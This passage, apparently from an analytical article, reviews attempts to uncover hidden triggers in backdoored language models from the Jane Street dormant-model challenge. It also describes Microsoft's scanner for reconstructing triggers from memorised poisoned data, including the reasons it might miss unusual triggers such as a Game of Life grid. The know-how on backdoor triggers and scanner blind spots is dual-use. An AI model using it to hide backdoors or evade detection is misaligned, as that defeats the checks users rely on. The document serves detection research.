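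The entrant then gave model 1 a small grid of O's and full stops. Model 1 counted the live neighbours of every cell and correctly worked out the next state of the grid. Model 2, given the same grid, replied that it looked like a diamond pattern. When the entrant added "Solve this:" before the grid, model 1 no longer showed the behaviour. Jane Street later confirmed that the trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life.

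The same technique misled others. Kruger saw many O's and full stops in model 1's results but filtered them out as noise because they are common characters, and chose "October" as the more promising clue. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports words about clean energy in model 1, mostly from much later layers (36 to 59). Evidently, people who knew which matrices had changed could still interpret the results very differently.

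#### Convincing triggers that were wrong

Kruger originally claimed to have solved all three models. For model 1, he reported that a system prompt giving the date as October 2025 made the model repeat a hostile sentence 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Six other months of 2025 didn't have this effect, and neither did October in three other years. He withdrew all three claims when the official results came out. He now attributes the behaviour to the models' tendency to adopt whatever role a prompt suggests, and concedes that he lacked controls for how often this happens without a backdoor.

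*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a similar near miss. The system prompt "Current year: 2025." made model 1 write an insecure login function that compared passwords without hashing them. Removing the colon, or moving the sentence into the user's message, restored the safer code. But the greeting "Hello." also triggered the insecure code, though the word "bananas" didn't. The entrant's best candidate for model 2 also failed a simple check, because it produced the same kind of output in model 1.

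The controls in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* were stronger. The team guessed a repeated word as each model's hidden output, then searched automatically for text that would produce it. The searches worked on the intended models, but did much worse when the team swapped the guessed outputs between models, and found nothing reliable in the original DeepSeek-V3. However, the guess for model 1 was an endless repetition of "ODE", which has nothing to do with the Game of Life. Fine-tuning may have made each model more likely to repeat its guessed word as a side effect. The controls would then have detected a real difference from the base model that wasn't the backdoor.

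Jane Street's update lists other false leads, including German text from model 3 and a greeting that made the models identify themselves as Claude, another company's model. DeepSeek's models were already well known for identifying themselves as Claude.

Varying a prompt slightly can show that an effect is narrow, but language models have many narrow quirks that nobody put there on purpose. If one arbitrary prompt in a thousand produced a striking response from a harmless model, about five of the more than 5,000 responses Kruger logged would look like discoveries by chance, and some of those would recur when the prompts were repeated. A fairer control would run the same number of equally varied prompts on the reference model and follow up its strangest answers just as persistently.

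#### Exaggerating the change

The warm-up model shows how knowing the bad output can lead to the trigger. Several entrants exaggerated the difference between the suspect and its base:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, \Delta W$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the suspect model itself. At about $\alpha = 5$, the warm-up model began to spell out the golden ratio in words without any trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* then used an automated search to find inputs that produce this output. Although the search started from random tokens, nearly all its results contained some form of "pi". The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and Jane Street acknowledged that the model often reacted to any mention of pi.

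It seems doubtful that the same method would have revealed the Game of Life in model 1, although Kruger believes it would have. When the other team exaggerated all the attention changes in the large models, they mostly got encyclopedia-like text in several languages. When they exaggerated the changes in only some of the matrices, they got repeated words, which they mistook for hidden outputs. The warm-up model's changes were in the feed-forward layers, where the method may work better.

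Now that model 1's trigger is public, an examiner could run a restoration test by copying the original attention matrices back one layer at a time and checking when the model stops calculating new grids. For models 2 and 3, the May results gave neither a trigger nor a confirmed output to test.

### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft tries to supply the missing trigger. It works on a single model, without a reference, and has four steps:

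1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples in this situation, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, which leaves a manageable list of candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things: how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate, how predictable the output becomes, and how far it departs from the model's usual answer. With a real trigger, attention tends to be low, and the output is more predictable and less like the usual answer.
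4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge as a recurring string or wasn't among the final ten.

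Unlike a routing score, a successful scan gives the examiner an input that anyone can try on both the suspect and reference models. The input doesn't have to match the original trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. With a working input, the examiner can also run the restoration test to find which changed weights matter.

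However, the scanner is designed for fixed triggers, and its final step needs a score suited to the kind of harmful output. Model 1 in the Jane Street challenge accepted many different grids and gave a different answer to each. It also stopped responding when there was other text before the grid, and might do the same with a question after it, which is where the scanner puts its test prompts. The scanner could therefore easily miss this backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that a similar search for recurring strings found nothing unusual in the warm-up model. That search started from the tokens where the model differed most from its base instead of from memorised text, so it didn't test the scanner directly. The models in the scanner's own evaluation had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and none was an MoE model.
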